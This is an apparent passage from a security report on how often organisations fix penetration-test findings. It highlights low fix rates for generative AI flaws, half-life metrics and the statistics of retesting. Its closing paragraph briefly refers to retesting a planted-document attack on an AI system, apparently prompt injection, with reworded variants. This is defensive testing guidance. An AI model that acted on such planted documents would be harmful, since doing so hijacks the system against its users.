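The table compares the low repair rates for AI flaws with the overall rates, using figures from Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, BetaNews' *Organizations fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025) and Cobalt's 2026 results.

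| Findings | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| All exploitable flaws, 2025 | Less than half |
| Serious flaws, 2025 | 69% |
| Serious flaws in generative AI applications, 2025 | 21% |
| High-risk flaws in AI applications, 2026 | 38% |

Business Wire also reports that 95% of firms had tested their generative AI applications in the previous year. That is hard to reconcile with Clone Systems' experience that clients almost never list AI, unless Cobalt and Clone Systems deal with very different clients. If the 95% is roughly right for Cobalt's respondents, they were much better at testing AI than at fixing it.

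The overall fix rate can make a typical organisation look worse than it is. Cobalt explains that most organisations fix the large majority of their high-risk findings, while a smaller group with huge backlogs pulls the rate down. Suppose nine firms each have ten findings and fix nine, while a tenth has 210 and fixes 69. Together they fix 150 of 300, or half, although nine of the ten firms fix 90%.

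A client can learn more from how quickly it fixes what testers find. Cyentia Institute recommends measuring the half-life of high-risk findings, which is the time it takes to fix half of them. Cobalt reports a half-life of 10 days for the best teams and 249 days for the slowest group. If a team in the slowest group kept fixing these findings at the same rate, about 36% would still be open when the testers returned a year later.

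Anyone measuring whether an organisation meets its repair deadlines should use the repair records rather than ask senior managers. In the 2026 survey by Cyentia Institute and Cobalt, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

Testers also need to check that a repair worked. For a SQL injection flaw, repeating the original attack and a few variations is usually enough. An AI flaw that appeared in 12% of attempts would pass a single retest 88% of the time even if nothing had changed. Testers would need 24 clean attempts to bring that chance below 5%, and about 300 to put the upper bound on the attack's success rate near 1%. They should also repeat the attack with several rewordings of the planted document.
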